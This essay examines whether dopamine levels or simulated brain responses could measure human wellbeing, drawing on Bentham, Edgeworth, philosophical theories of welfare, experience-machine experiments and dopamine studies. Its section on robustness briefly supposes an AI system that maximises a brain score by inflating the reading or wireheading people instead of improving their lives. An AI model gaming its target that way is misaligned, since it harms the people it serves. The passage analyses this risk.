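# Brain chemistry and simulated brains as measures of human wellbeing

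## What is proposed and what a wellbeing measure must do

A brain-based measure of wellbeing is a number, taken from the chemistry or activity of a person's brain, that its advocates treat as a sign of how well that person is doing. Wellbeing, also called welfare here, is how well a life, or part of one, goes for the person living it. The idea of measuring it from the body is old, and has attracted economists, neuroscientists and, more recently, people who think about what goals to give an artificial intelligence (AI).

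At its simplest, the proposal is to choose between options by their estimated effects on people's brains. Suppose a city council owns an empty lot that could become a park, a cinema or a car park. For each option, someone estimates how much dopamine or serotonin, two chemicals that brain cells use to signal to one another, it would release in the people who live nearby. The council adds up the estimates and builds the option with the highest total. In a newer variant, the council runs a film of each option through a computer model of the brain and compares the predicted responses, without measuring any residents. An AI system could also be given this rule as its goal and use it to choose among its own possible actions.

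Brain chemistry is an appealing measure of wellbeing because it is broadly the same across people, even those who disagree about values to the point of war. A computer program also needs something definite to maximise, and "human flourishing" is not definite. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* starts from that difficulty, arguing that talk of serving humanity does little until someone makes it precise enough to write into code or law. A chemical concentration is precise, but whether it measures the right thing depends on which signal is meant and how it will be used.

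### Chemical, recorded and simulated signals

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, use brief electrical pulses and chemicals to send signals. When a pulse reaches the end of a neuron, the cell releases molecules of a neurotransmitter into the narrow gap before the next one. The molecules bind to receptors, proteins on the receiving cell that respond to that particular chemical, and make the cell more or less likely to fire, depending on the receptor. The same neurotransmitter can therefore excite one cell and inhibit another. Dopamine and serotonin both work this way, so an instruction to "raise dopamine" is incomplete unless it specifies where in the brain, for how long and at which receptors. A chemical score for wellbeing must specify the same things.

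Researchers can also measure the activity of neurons instead of chemicals, usually with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons draw in fresh blood, so a rise in the signal suggests that nearby cells have been working harder. The rise comes some seconds late and is spread out over time, and each point in the image combines signals from a great many cells. *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, a write-up by a group that struggled with such data, calls fMRI itself a proxy signal. It shows where blood flows, but not what the cells there are computing. An ordinary fMRI scan also does not detect dopamine or serotonin, though people often talk as if it did.

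Brain activity can also be predicted instead of recorded, using a statistical model called a brain-encoding model that predicts it from what a person sees, hears or reads. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) presents one called TRIBE v2, which takes in video, sound and text. Its developers trained it on about 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on recordings they had held back. Its predictions correlated with those recordings better than chance across a wide range of brain regions. The documentation of the Brain Encoding Response Generator, a software package that runs the model, describes the output as one predicted value per second at each of up to 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These values estimate what a scanner would record, not what a person feels, so they miss whatever the scanner misses and add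 the model's own errors. The model also contains no simulated neurons and is not a whole-brain emulation, which would be detailed enough to reproduce how one particular brain works. Nobody has built such an emulation of a human brain.

### Describing, guiding policy, and serving as a target

A poor brain measure of wellbeing matters more when a government uses it to rank policies than when a psychologist uses it to describe how pleasure differs from relief, where the result is a poor paper. Japan's state research funder, JST, has paid for an attempt to build a measure for ranking policies. According to JST's *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* (2023), society needs a way to measure the "goodness" of each policy, and no such index can succeed without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. The project therefore aims to build that comparison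 from brain indicators. The team hopes later to estimate utility from ordinary camera data and to apply the method to transport policy in smart cities. Up to fiscal 2022, it had mostly chosen methods, designed experiments and made early recordings, and it had not produced a working index.

A signal can also be a target that a machine is set to raise. This has already been done on a small scale. In *Towards generative AI based fMRI paradigms*, Gallitto (2025) showed people in a scanner a flickering checkerboard while a learning program adjusted its contrast and frequency to find the setting that produced the strongest response in the primary visual cortex. The program's reward was that response, measured over 5 seconds of flicker and 11 seconds of rest. An engineer could use the same design but instead compute the reward from a brain region whose activity someone equates with happiness.

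Simulated brain activity can be scored without a scanner. *Ad Brain Scorer*, a small web tool, runs adverts through TRIBE v2, sorts the predicted activity into seven categories and gives each category a score between 0 and 1, so that users can compare adverts. The council's procedure is the same, except that it scores building plans. According to the tool's notes, the scores are relative and are predictions, not brain measurements.

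### Bentham's sum and Edgeworth's machine

Jeremy Bentham described a sum like the council's in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He was the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form. Utilitarianism is, roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. On his account, a pleasure counts for more if it is more intense, lasts longer, is more certain or comes sooner. An act also counts for more if it has greater fecundity, the chance that more pleasures will follow, or greater purity, the chance that pains will not. The seventh dimension is extent, the number of people the act affects. To judge an act, Bentham adds up one person's pleasures and subtracts their pains, then does the same for everyone else affected and adds up the balances.

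Bentham did not expect anyone to run the full procedure before every decision, only to keep it in view. McFadden (2013) points out in *The New Science of Pleasure* that Bentham and his followers showed little interest in measuring happiness. Bentham's list is still useful for judging a dopamine score. A momentary reading could at best capture intensity, and a continuous recording could add duration. Fecundity and purity depend on what follows the pleasure, which a reading taken at the time does not show.

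Almost a century later an economist imagined the missing instrument. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), described a "hedonimeter", a "psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual". Its index would flicker with the passions, steady itself during intellectual work, and trace a curve on a moving surface. If p(t) is the height of pleasure at time t, then happiness between two moments is the area under the curve between them,

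H = ∫ p(t) dt,

and the happiness of a population is the sum of these areas over everyone in it.

To measure an area, Edgeworth needed a unit, and he chose the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He counted all such increases as equal. He argued that if someone preferred one barely noticeable increase to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasant, so it would contain at least two noticeable steps, which contradicts the assumption that it was barely noticeable. He admitted that this was not a real proof. He then extended the axiom to other people, so that a barely noticeable increase counts the same whoever has it. He answered the objection that we only infer other people's pleasures by saying that many measurements can make up for a less perfect instrument. More measurements can reduce random error, but they would not reveal whether each of Ann's smallest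 noticeable steps is twice as pleasant as each of Ben's.

He also accepted that if some people have a greater capacity for pleasure, the largest total may require giving them more of the means to it. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) interprets the scheme as an attempt to turn utilitarianism into an exact science, based on evolutionary biology and on psychophysics, the study of how sensation varies with its physical causes. Edgeworth never had to show that the index tracked pleasure, because he defined the machine as following the verdict of consciousness, apart from random error. Anyone using a real scanner would have to show that its readings track pleasure.

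### Why economists gave up measuring pleasure

The American economist Irving Fisher wanted a workable measure of utility as much as Edgeworth did. According to Colander's *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility* (2007), Fisher doubted that physiology would provide one and proposed to infer utility from what people do. Fisher wrote in 1892 that it was not the economist's province "to build a theory of psychology".

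Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist, turned this reserve into a theory of choice. To predict what a shopper will buy, an economist needs only the order of her preferences. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 300, 2 and 1. The sizes of the gaps don't affect what she buys, so the theory can leave them out, along with pleasure. Economists call this position ordinalism. Lenfant notes in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* that Pareto himself wavered over whether people can compare the sizes of gaps. Still, he broke with the earlier economics of choice, which Bruni and Sugden (2007) describe in *The road not taken* as resting on theoretical and experimental psychology.

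In London, Robbins (1932) defended ordinalism on methodological grounds. *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* treated comparisons of different people's satisfaction as a threat to the scientific standing of economics. Kawamata traces Robbins's argument to the sociologist Max Weber, who stressed the difference between analysing what is and judging what ought to be. Colander dates the end of attempts to measure utility to the 1930s.

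A better instrument answers only one of the economists' objections. Brain scanning might supply the measurement of pleasure that Edgeworth lacked, but a theory of prices would still not need it, and whose gain matters more would still be a judgement rather than a fact of physiology. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Do our brains make us utilitarians* is more optimistic. It reports that the brain seems to value food, money and music in one "common currency" of reward, and argues that this answers old objections to Bentham's kind of calculation. The finding does suggest how a person can compare unlike things, but the quantity the brain uses to choose need not measure what is good for the person, since smokers, for example, choose cigarettes that harm them.

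Ordinalism also had a drawback, in that it left economists able to say a good deal about what people choose but much less about how they fare. Jamison finds that stance "slightly bizarre" and wants neuroscience to supplement surveys as evidence of wellbeing, but denies that it is a panacea. This claim is much more modest than the council's and much easier to defend.

### The tests a proposal must pass

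There are five, and the order matters, because a superb reading of the wrong thing is no use to anybody.

A proposal needs, to begin with, a defensible account of wellbeing. Under hedonism, the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person living it, a perfect pleasure meter would be enough. Under most rival views it would miss something, such as whether people get what they want or have real friends. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, a conceptual paper, shows formally where this choice enters. A brain reading n is a noisy trace of some quantity x in a model of how a person decides:

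n = f(x) + ε,

where ε is the noise. The merit of a policy is the expected total of a separate function, U, which gives how good each outcome is for the person. Readings of n are evidence about x, and they do not determine U. The council's rule quietly writes n where U belongs.

Zhu uses smoking as an example. The same cigarette purchases fit two theories, one in which the smoker follows a consistent long-term plan and another in which cues trigger lapses. Brain recordings could in principle distinguish between these theories, but they could not establish whether the smoker's welfare consists of health, long-run preference or tonight's enjoyment. Fumagalli (2018), in *(F)utility Exposed*, goes further, arguing that neuropsychological measures of utility could not directly inform welfare judgements even if every technical problem were solved. That seems too strong for a convinced hedonist,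 for whom an accurate measure of pleasure would bear directly on welfare. The hedonist would still have to defend hedonism on grounds other than brain data.

The signal must also be readable for the people affected when the decision is made. The council cannot scan residents' responses to a park that has not been built, so it needs a forecast of their brain readings. Much of the appeal of simulated brains is that they could supply one.

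A wellbeing measure must also be valid. Psychologists use the word construct for something they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it tracks the construct it claims to measure. The evidence for this has to be indirect. The measure should agree with other signs of the same thing, stay the same when only something else changes, and behave as the theory of the construct predicts. A dopamine score that rose whenever people reported joy would gain some support, but would lose most of it if it rose just as much with surprise or craving. Zhu also asks that the link hold across many tasks, and that it either stay stable from person to person or vary in ways researchers can model. These tests pose a problem for anyone who hopes to replace self-report, a person's own rating of feelings or life, because self-reports are the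 main thing researchers have to check a brain measure against.

The fourth requirement is a usable scale. A ranking is enough to show that someone feels better today than yesterday, but the council wants to add up scores. Suppose plan A gives a resident one bad hour and one excellent hour, and plan B gives two middling ones. If bad, middling and excellent hours score 1, 2 and 10, A totals 11 and B totals 4. If they score 1, 9 and 10, the ranking of hours is the same, but A totals 11 and B totals 18. Adding up hours therefore requires an interval scale, on which equal gaps represent equal differences in wellbeing. In Lenfant's terms, any two acceptable scorings U and V are then related by V = aU + b, with a greater than zero. If one plan covers more hours than the other, the scale also needs a real zero point, because adding the same positive b to every hour would favour the longer plan. Adding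 across people requires a unit that they share. The 0.5 on *Ad Brain Scorer* marks average predicted activity, which is not a natural boundary between pleasure and pain. Zizzo (2002) concluded that dopamine is not a general measure of utility.

The remaining test is robustness, which means that the measure keeps tracking wellbeing when someone tries to raise the reading. A valid measure can still fail this test. A thermometer, for example, registers the temperature of its own bulb. In an undisturbed room, the bulb and the air settle at the same temperature, so the reading is an excellent measure of the room's temperature, and comparing it with other thermometers will only confirm this. But suppose a caretaker is paid according to the reading. He could repair the boiler, or he could hold a lit match near the bulb, raising the reading to 30 degrees while the room stays at 12. The thermometer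 would still measure its bulb correctly, but the reading would no longer show the room's temperature, because the bulb and the air stay at the same temperature only when nobody heats the bulb separately.

A drug that releases dopamine may raise a brain measure without improving wellbeing, just as a match held to a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Validity studies mostly test a measure in situations that researchers can find or stage, but a search for the highest possible score will turn up stranger situations if they score better. Zhu warns that a machine that maximised activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, might push people towards quick rewards that leave them worse off in the long run. AI Safety Book's *Happiness* lists wireheading, the direct stimulation of a reward signal without the good things that normally cause it, among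 the problems of making happiness an AI's goal. These are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once it becomes a target. A psychologist who only records the signal has little reason to inflate it. An official whose budget depends on the score has some reason, and a machine that pursues only the score will inflate it whenever that is easier than improving wellbeing.

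## Deciding what wellbeing is

A theory of wellbeing identifies what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. Money doesn't qualify, because people want it for what it buys. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting theories of wellbeing into three families, which are hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) still uses this division. Survey researchers often rely on another idea, life satisfaction, and the philosopher Daniel Haybron has proposed an account of happiness that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three families. These views differ on how much of wellbeing consists of mental states, and so on how much of it a brain scanner could ever measure.

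### What a brain signal could measure on each theory

Hedonism gives a brain measure the largest role, because if wellbeing is only pleasure, a perfect pleasure meter would measure all of it. Even so, the meter's designer would have to decide what makes one pleasure worth more than another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp describes a soul choosing between eighty years of rich human life and life as a barely sentient oyster, which would feel faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If only intensity and duration count, a long enough oyster life must be better. John Stuart Mill avoided that conclusion by arguing that the quality of a pleasure also counts. He thought the pleasure of reading Shakespeare was worth more, by its nature, than any amount of animal pleasure. If Mill was right, a meter would have to distinguish kinds of pleasure as well as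 amounts, and someone would have to decide what each kind is worth.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Getting what one wants is an event in the world rather than a feeling. A novelist who wants readers to love her book gets her wish when they love it, even if she never finds out. A brain scanner might detect how strongly she wants this, but not whether readers love the book. A brain signal therefore measures, at best, one component of wellbeing, the person's desires.

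Philosophers have also had to restrict which desires count towards wellbeing. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes an intense desire for another dose every morning, with a free and endless supply. If every fulfilled desire adds to wellbeing, taking up the drug would make a person better off. One solution is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Another is to count what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts, because a man who has lived in a monastery since childhood may want to stay only because he can't picture any other life. A brain scan could plausibly detect a craving, but not what the monk would want if he knew what other lives were like.

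According to objective-list theories, several things, typically including knowledge and friendship, make a life go better in their own right. Pleasure is often on the list, so a brain signal could measure that one item. Someone who left pleasure off could still treat the signal as evidence of something that helps people get the listed goods, since cheerful people may find it easier to keep friends. Critics call these lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid view, on which friendship benefits a person only if she enjoys or wants it. A brain measure of pleasure might then show that she enjoys the friendship, but researchers would need other evidence that the friendship exists.

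Life-satisfaction theories make wellbeing depend on a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. That judgement is a mental state, so on the simplest version a perfect decoder of it would measure wellbeing fully, though asking the person would be easier. Dopamine or momentary pleasure would be at most an unreliable cause of the judgement, since the parents of a newborn may be miserable at four in the morning and still rate their lives highly. L. W. Sumner's version, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), also requires the person to be informed about the life they are judging. No brain scan could check that, because it depends on whether the person's beliefs are true.

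Haybron's emotional-state theory, set out in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), identifies happiness with a person's overall emotional condition, including their moods and how readily they fall into them. A small pleasure, such as eating a biscuit, barely counts if it leaves the person's mood unchanged. A brain signal might measure happiness in this sense, but it would have to capture how easily the person becomes anxious or cheerful, which activity at one moment may not show. Hawkins (2016) notes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that Haybron does not equate happiness with wellbeing, so even a perfect measure of happiness would cover only one component of wellbeing.

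### Two accounts of pleasure

A hedonist has to decide what pleasure is before building a pleasure meter. People enjoy eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo, and these experiences do not obviously share a sensation.

On the felt-quality account, pleasures share a pleasant tone that runs through otherwise different experiences. Crisp (2006) defends this view in *Hedonism Reconsidered*. Elsewhere he compares pleasures with colours, since red and blue are both colours even though they look nothing alike.

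On the attitudinal account, an experience is a pleasure because of the person's attitude to it. Two diners can feel the same burn from a chilli while only one enjoys it. Chris Heathwood explains this by desire. Roughly, a sensation is a pleasure when the person wants, for its own sake, to be having it now. Bramble (2016) therefore counts Heathwood as both a hedonist and a desire theorist. Fred Feldman instead starts from the attitude of being pleased about something, which need not involve a pleasant sensation. A woman with toothache can be pleased that her son has passed his exams.

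On the felt-quality account, a researcher would look for a pattern of brain activity that hamburgers, Shakespeare and water polo all produce and that grows with the pleasure. On Heathwood's account, the researcher would need a signal that the person wants the sensation they are having at that moment. A general signal of desire would be too broad, because it would also pick up a craving for an absent cigarette. On Feldman's account, the signal would have to show both that the woman is thinking of her son's exams and that she is pleased about them. A meter built to detect pleasant sensations would miss her delight and give her a poor score because of the tooth.

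Brain data might not settle this dispute either. If researchers found no common pattern, that would give some support to Heathwood and Feldman, but Crisp could reasonably reply that the scanner's resolution was too low to detect one.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to the idea that only experiences matter to wellbeing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact she floated in a tank. Once inside she would believe it was all real. Other people could plug in too, so she need not stay out to look after them. Hawkins sets out the argument roughly like this:

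1. If wellbeing depends only on experiences, most people who consider the machine will want to plug in.
2. Most people who consider it do not want to plug in.
3. Therefore, wellbeing does not depend only on experiences.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Hawkins doubts premise 1, because people may refuse the machine for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. She would refuse it because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she would want to know that even if knowing did her no good. To set such reasons aside, we would need to know which desires concern a person's own wellbeing, and that already requires a theory of wellbeing.

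The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* favors a more cautious version of the argument: most people seem to care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them. This version depends on ruling out other explanations, and philosophers have tested several of them in experiments.

### What happened when people answered the question

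In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the offer of an experience machine by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in one by mistake. They could go back to their real lives or stay, with no memory of the conversation. When he told them nothing about the life outside, 54 per cent chose reality, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent did. Even when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, only 50 per cent did.

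De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013) gives an everyday example in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. When experimenters randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to let them swap, only about 10 per cent did. People may refuse Nozick's machine for a similar reason.

De Brigard's results are weaker evidence for hedonism than they seem. People in his scenarios are already in the machine, so status quo bias pushes them towards staying, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Hawkins adds that this machine had supplied an ordinary life, with good and bad in it, rather than the best life imaginable. The answers therefore suggest that people do not think machine life is terrible, but they may still think a good real life is better. The groups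 were also small, with 24 students for each version, according to Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios. In one, a stranger named Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. The students had to ignore his family and society and choose what was best for Boris himself. About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent of students who read Nozick's original scenario. By Weijers's own breakdown, neutralising the status quo accounts for only about 12 percentage points of the gap, choosing for a stranger for another 12, and removing other distractions for about 16.

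Real relationships seem to matter as well. Weijers later asked 140 Americans online about a revised version of Nozick's offer, and 42 per cent thought that accepting was best for them. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, the figure was 68 per cent. A hedonist can attribute the difference to fear of a lonely life outside. But in both versions the machine supplied enhanced copies of the people they loved, so some of those who declined may have wanted to be with the real people.

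Someone who values reality could still choose the machine for Boris if the extra pleasure were large enough. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality. The form had no "equally good" option, which a hedonist would choose. Rowland answers that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Weijers and Nicholls's *Freebie Problem* (2018) raises a harder difficulty. If both lives are equally pleasant, reality is a "freebie" because choosing it gives up no pleasure, so even someone who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should choose it in case they are wrong.

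The variation of the experience machine closest to brain chemistry replaces the machine with a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of participants would accept the machine and 53 per cent would accept the pill. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world, so the result suggests that many people object less to artificial pleasure than to losing that contact. The encyclopedia also reports that Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces pure pleasure. 5.3 per cent thought it a good future to aim for, though their answers may reflect moral judgements as well as judgements about wellbeing.

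### What hedonists can reply

Hedonists can defend their view even if these polls go against them. Crisp thinks their best reply is to admit that the machine seems a bad choice and explain why. People often get more pleasure when they don't aim at it. A chess player who keeps checking whether she is enjoying the game will enjoy it less than one who cares about winning. People who believe that friendship and achievement matter in themselves probably end up with more pleasure, so a hedonist can welcome the belief while thinking it false. Rawlette (2010) argues along similar lines, and adds that our intuitions do not always change when a story tells us to ignore something. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral concerns interfere with our judgment, since a person in the machine cannot contribute to the world.

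These replies explain how people could come to value reality even if hedonism were true, but they do not show that hedonism is true, because people would also value reality if reality were good for them.

Feldman has suggested a different defence of hedonism, in which a pleasure counts for more when the person takes it in something true. Berkovski, in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, objects that this makes hedonism indistinguishable from rival views. It would also mean that no scanner could measure part of wellbeing, because a brain looks the same whether the person's belief is true or false.

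The experience machine no longer quickly refutes hedonism, but it still shows what a person must believe to rely on a brain measure alone. In a version Hawkins adapts from Crisp, Molly lives a happy century in the real world, and her twin Polly has the same experiences, moment for moment, in a machine. Nobody has to choose between the two lives, so status quo bias and worries about the machine breaking down don't affect the comparison. If the twins' brains match throughout, any brain measure gives them the same score. Anyone who thinks Molly had the better life must accept that even a perfect brain measure misses part of wellbeing.

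### Correlation, identity and value

People who talk about a "happiness signal" in the brain often run together three claims:

- Pleasure correlates with a certain brain state.
- Pleasure is that brain state.
- Wellbeing is pleasure.

Experiments can support the claim that a brain signal correlates with pleasure. If people report more pleasure when the signal rises, the signal is some evidence of pleasure. It is a stronger claim that pleasure is identical to a brain state, as water is to H₂O. If that is true, anything that produces the state, including an electrode, produces pleasure. Correlation alone cannot establish identity, since the brain state might instead cause pleasure or result from it.

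Hedonism is the claim that wellbeing is pleasure, and it does not follow from either of the other two claims. A philosopher can believe that pleasure is a brain state and that knowledge, as well as pleasure, makes life go better. A hedonist can deny that pleasure is physical.

A neural measure of wellbeing therefore needs some link from pleasure to wellbeing, and a second correlation may not be enough. Suppose a signal correlates with pleasure at r₁ = 0.7, and pleasure correlates with wellbeing at r₂ = 0.7. The correlation between the signal and wellbeing can then lie anywhere in the range

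r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)),

which is 0.49 ± 0.51, or from −0.02 to 1. Two respectable correlations are compatible with no relationship at all between the signal and wellbeing. To find out where in the range the truth lies, a researcher would have to measure wellbeing some other way, and would need a theory of wellbeing to do it. Hedonism closes the gap by making r₂ exactly 1, so that the signal tracks wellbeing just as well as it tracks pleasure, at 0.7.

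Whether the signal is pleasure itself or only correlates with it matters most to someone who plans to push the signal as high as possible, because a correlation may then fail, as it did with the caretaker's thermometer. Even if the signal is pleasure itself, raising it would guarantee only pleasure.

Neuroscience has some bearing on whether pleasure is good. Katz (2008) argues that it could weaken our confidence that pleasure is good, by showing that our judgements about pleasure are recent adaptations for telling shared stories that help us cooperate. It could also strengthen that confidence, by showing that these judgements respond to something deep in our biology. But even if we found that pleasure is good, we still wouldn't know whether anything else is.

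### The faithful partner and the unfaithful one

Two hypothetical women, Clara and Dora, have identical brain states throughout a year. Each wants a faithful partner, believes she has one and is happy about it. Clara is right, but Dora's partner is having an affair that she never discovers and that never affects her experience. Sumner used a case of this kind, and Hawkins notes that it makes the same point as Nozick's machine without any science fiction.

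| Theory | Who is better off? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, felt-quality | Neither | Their experiences are equally pleasant |
| Hedonism, attitudinal | Neither | They are equally pleased with their lives |
| Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism | Clara | She is pleased about something true |
| Desire theory | Clara | Both want a faithful partner and only Clara has one |
| Objective list | Clara, if the list includes knowledge or real love | Dora lacks these goods |
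| Life satisfaction, simple version | Neither | They judge their lives equally good |
| Life satisfaction, Sumner's version | Clara | Dora's judgement rests on a false belief |
| Haybron's emotional-state theory | They are equally happy, which leaves wellbeing open | Happiness is not the whole of wellbeing |

Any measure that reads only Clara's and Dora's brains gives the same result for both, because their brains match. Some philosophers would question the set-up, because they think the content of an experience depends partly on the outside world, so Clara and Dora have different experiences. Even if they are right, a brain scanner would still give the same reading for both.

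The theories that say Clara is better off also differ about what Dora is missing. Hawkins distinguishes the value of the facts being as a person wants them from the value of knowing the facts. Suppose a friend of Dora's learns of the affair and wonders whether to tell her. If knowledge is good in itself, telling Dora improves her life in one respect, however miserable it makes her. On a desire theory, Dora is missing the faithful partner she wants, and telling her does not make her partner faithful, though it may let her look for someone who is. If the friend cares only about Dora's brain readings and expects the affair to stay secret, the friend should say nothing.

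## Testing dopamine as a measure of feeling

Even if wellbeing is just pleasure, measuring it in the brain requires a signal that tracks pleasure. Dopamine, often called the brain's pleasure chemical, is the popular candidate. Neuroscientists once had good reasons to agree, but most experiments since then link dopamine to learning and motivation instead, though a few results still link it to pleasure.

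### Why there is no single dopamine level

Most of the neurons that release dopamine are in two neighbouring clusters in the midbrain, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. Their fibres run to many places, including the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the striatum. Two parts of the striatum, the caudate and the nucleus accumbens, come up often in research on reward. According to *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, the caudate is more involved in dopamine release when people anticipate music they enjoy, and the nucleus accumbens is more involved when they hear it.

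Unpleasant events can lower dopamine in one part of the brain and raise it in another. *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum* reports that bursts of noise lowered dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of nine animals, and louder bursts lowered it further. *Melanocortin 4 receptor-expressing neurons in the lateral stripe of the striatum* reports that mice released dopamine in another part of the striatum both when they ate sugar and when they received an electric shock to the foot. A council that added up dopamine across regions would be combining changes that don't mean the same thing.

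Dopamine has a slow background level, called tonic, and brief bursts on top of it, called phasic. Suppose the background is 10 units, and every ten seconds a burst raises the level to 30 for half a second. The average is 11. If the background drifts up to 11 and there are no bursts, the average is also 11. An instrument that averages over minutes would give the same reading in both cases, although the accompanying experiences may be quite different.

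The same concentration of dopamine may also have different effects at different ages. *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan* cites estimates that dopamine receptors, and the transporters that clear dopamine away, become up to 10 per cent less dense with each decade of adult life. At 10 per cent a decade, a 70-year-old would have about two thirds of the receptors she had at 30.

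### Blood tests, scans and electrodes

A blood test would be cheap, but it would not measure dopamine in the brain, because other organs also make dopamine and very little of it crosses between the blood and the brain. To raise dopamine in the brain, doctors therefore prescribe levodopa (L-DOPA), which does cross and which the brain converts into dopamine. They usually add carbidopa, which stops the rest of the body from converting the levodopa first. Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012) gave volunteers this combination in *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*. They also cite evidence that 250 mg of levodopa more than doubles the amount of a dopamine breakdown product in the fluid inside the brain's cavities. That fluid is closer to the source than blood is, but a sample would not show which region released the dopamine or when.

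Positron emission tomography (PET) can show where the brain releases dopamine. Researchers inject a radioactive tracer that attaches to one type of dopamine receptor. Dopamine competes with the tracer for these receptors, so when the brain releases more dopamine, less tracer should attach. Researchers then calculate the binding potential, the ratio of tracer attached to the receptors to tracer in the tissue that is not attached to them. A fall in this ratio suggests that dopamine has displaced some of the tracer.

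In *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues (2026) scanned 15 people in silence, during pleasant music, and during the same music made dissonant by playing it at three pitches at once. The listeners rated the pleasant version 83.5 out of 100 on average and the dissonant version 30.5. Among the 13 people with complete scans, average binding in the striatum was 1.31 in silence and 1.27 with music, a drop of about 3 per cent. But across all 15 listeners it was 1.22 for both versions of the music, so on this measure people's dopamine systems responded to music whether or not they enjoyed it.

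Even the 3 per cent drop is uncertain, because the silent scans took place around nine in the morning and the music scans around three in the afternoon. Drugs that change dopamine levels also did not change the binding of this tracer in rats and monkeys, so the tracer may have missed a real difference between the two kinds of music. More generally, PET cannot show how a person felt at a particular moment in a piece of music. Each scan here lasted 90 minutes and gave one binding figure for the striatum.

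An electrode can track dopamine from moment to moment, but it has to be placed inside the brain. In *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context and value*, Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024) recorded from four people with Parkinson's disease who were awake during surgery to implant a brain stimulator. The researchers, mainly from Mount Sinai and Virginia Tech, placed a thin carbon-fibre electrode in part of the substantia nigra and rapidly and repeatedly changed its voltage. Chemicals near the tip reacted, each altering the current in its own way. A computer model trained on laboratory solutions of known concentration used the current to estimate dopamine and serotonin levels ten times a second.

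During the recordings, the patients played the ultimatum game, in which another player proposes a way to split $20. If the patient rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. The researchers had programmed all the offers, but the patients believed that humans had made half of them and a computer the rest. The supposed humans and the computer offered the same amounts, between $1 and $9. The patients accepted 75 per cent of the computer's offers but only 50 per cent of the supposedly human ones.

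Dopamine was higher overall when patients thought they were playing with humans, while serotonin showed no such difference. In the short term, dopamine rose when an offer was better than the one before and fell when it was worse, so a $5 offer would tend to raise it after a $3 offer and lower it after an $8 one. Serotonin followed the size of the current offer. Mount Sinai's *First-in-Human Study Reveals Dopamine and Serotonin Have Overlapping, Yet Distinctive Roles* notes that the team had never before been able to measure more than one neurotransmitter at a time.

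On about a third of the trials, the patients also rated how they felt about the game on a slider from a sad face to a happy one. Batten and colleagues found no sign that these ratings depended on the size of the offer or on whether the other player was human. Dopamine therefore differed between two conditions with no detectable difference in reported mood. With only four patients, the study could easily have missed a small difference in mood, but its result does not support using dopamine to measure mood.

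The study has other limits. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, though Batten and colleagues point out that a general shortage of dopamine cannot explain a difference between two conditions in the same patient. They also rescaled the readings from each operation separately. This suited their purpose, but readers cannot tell from the published results whether one patient had more dopamine than another, which a council would need to know.

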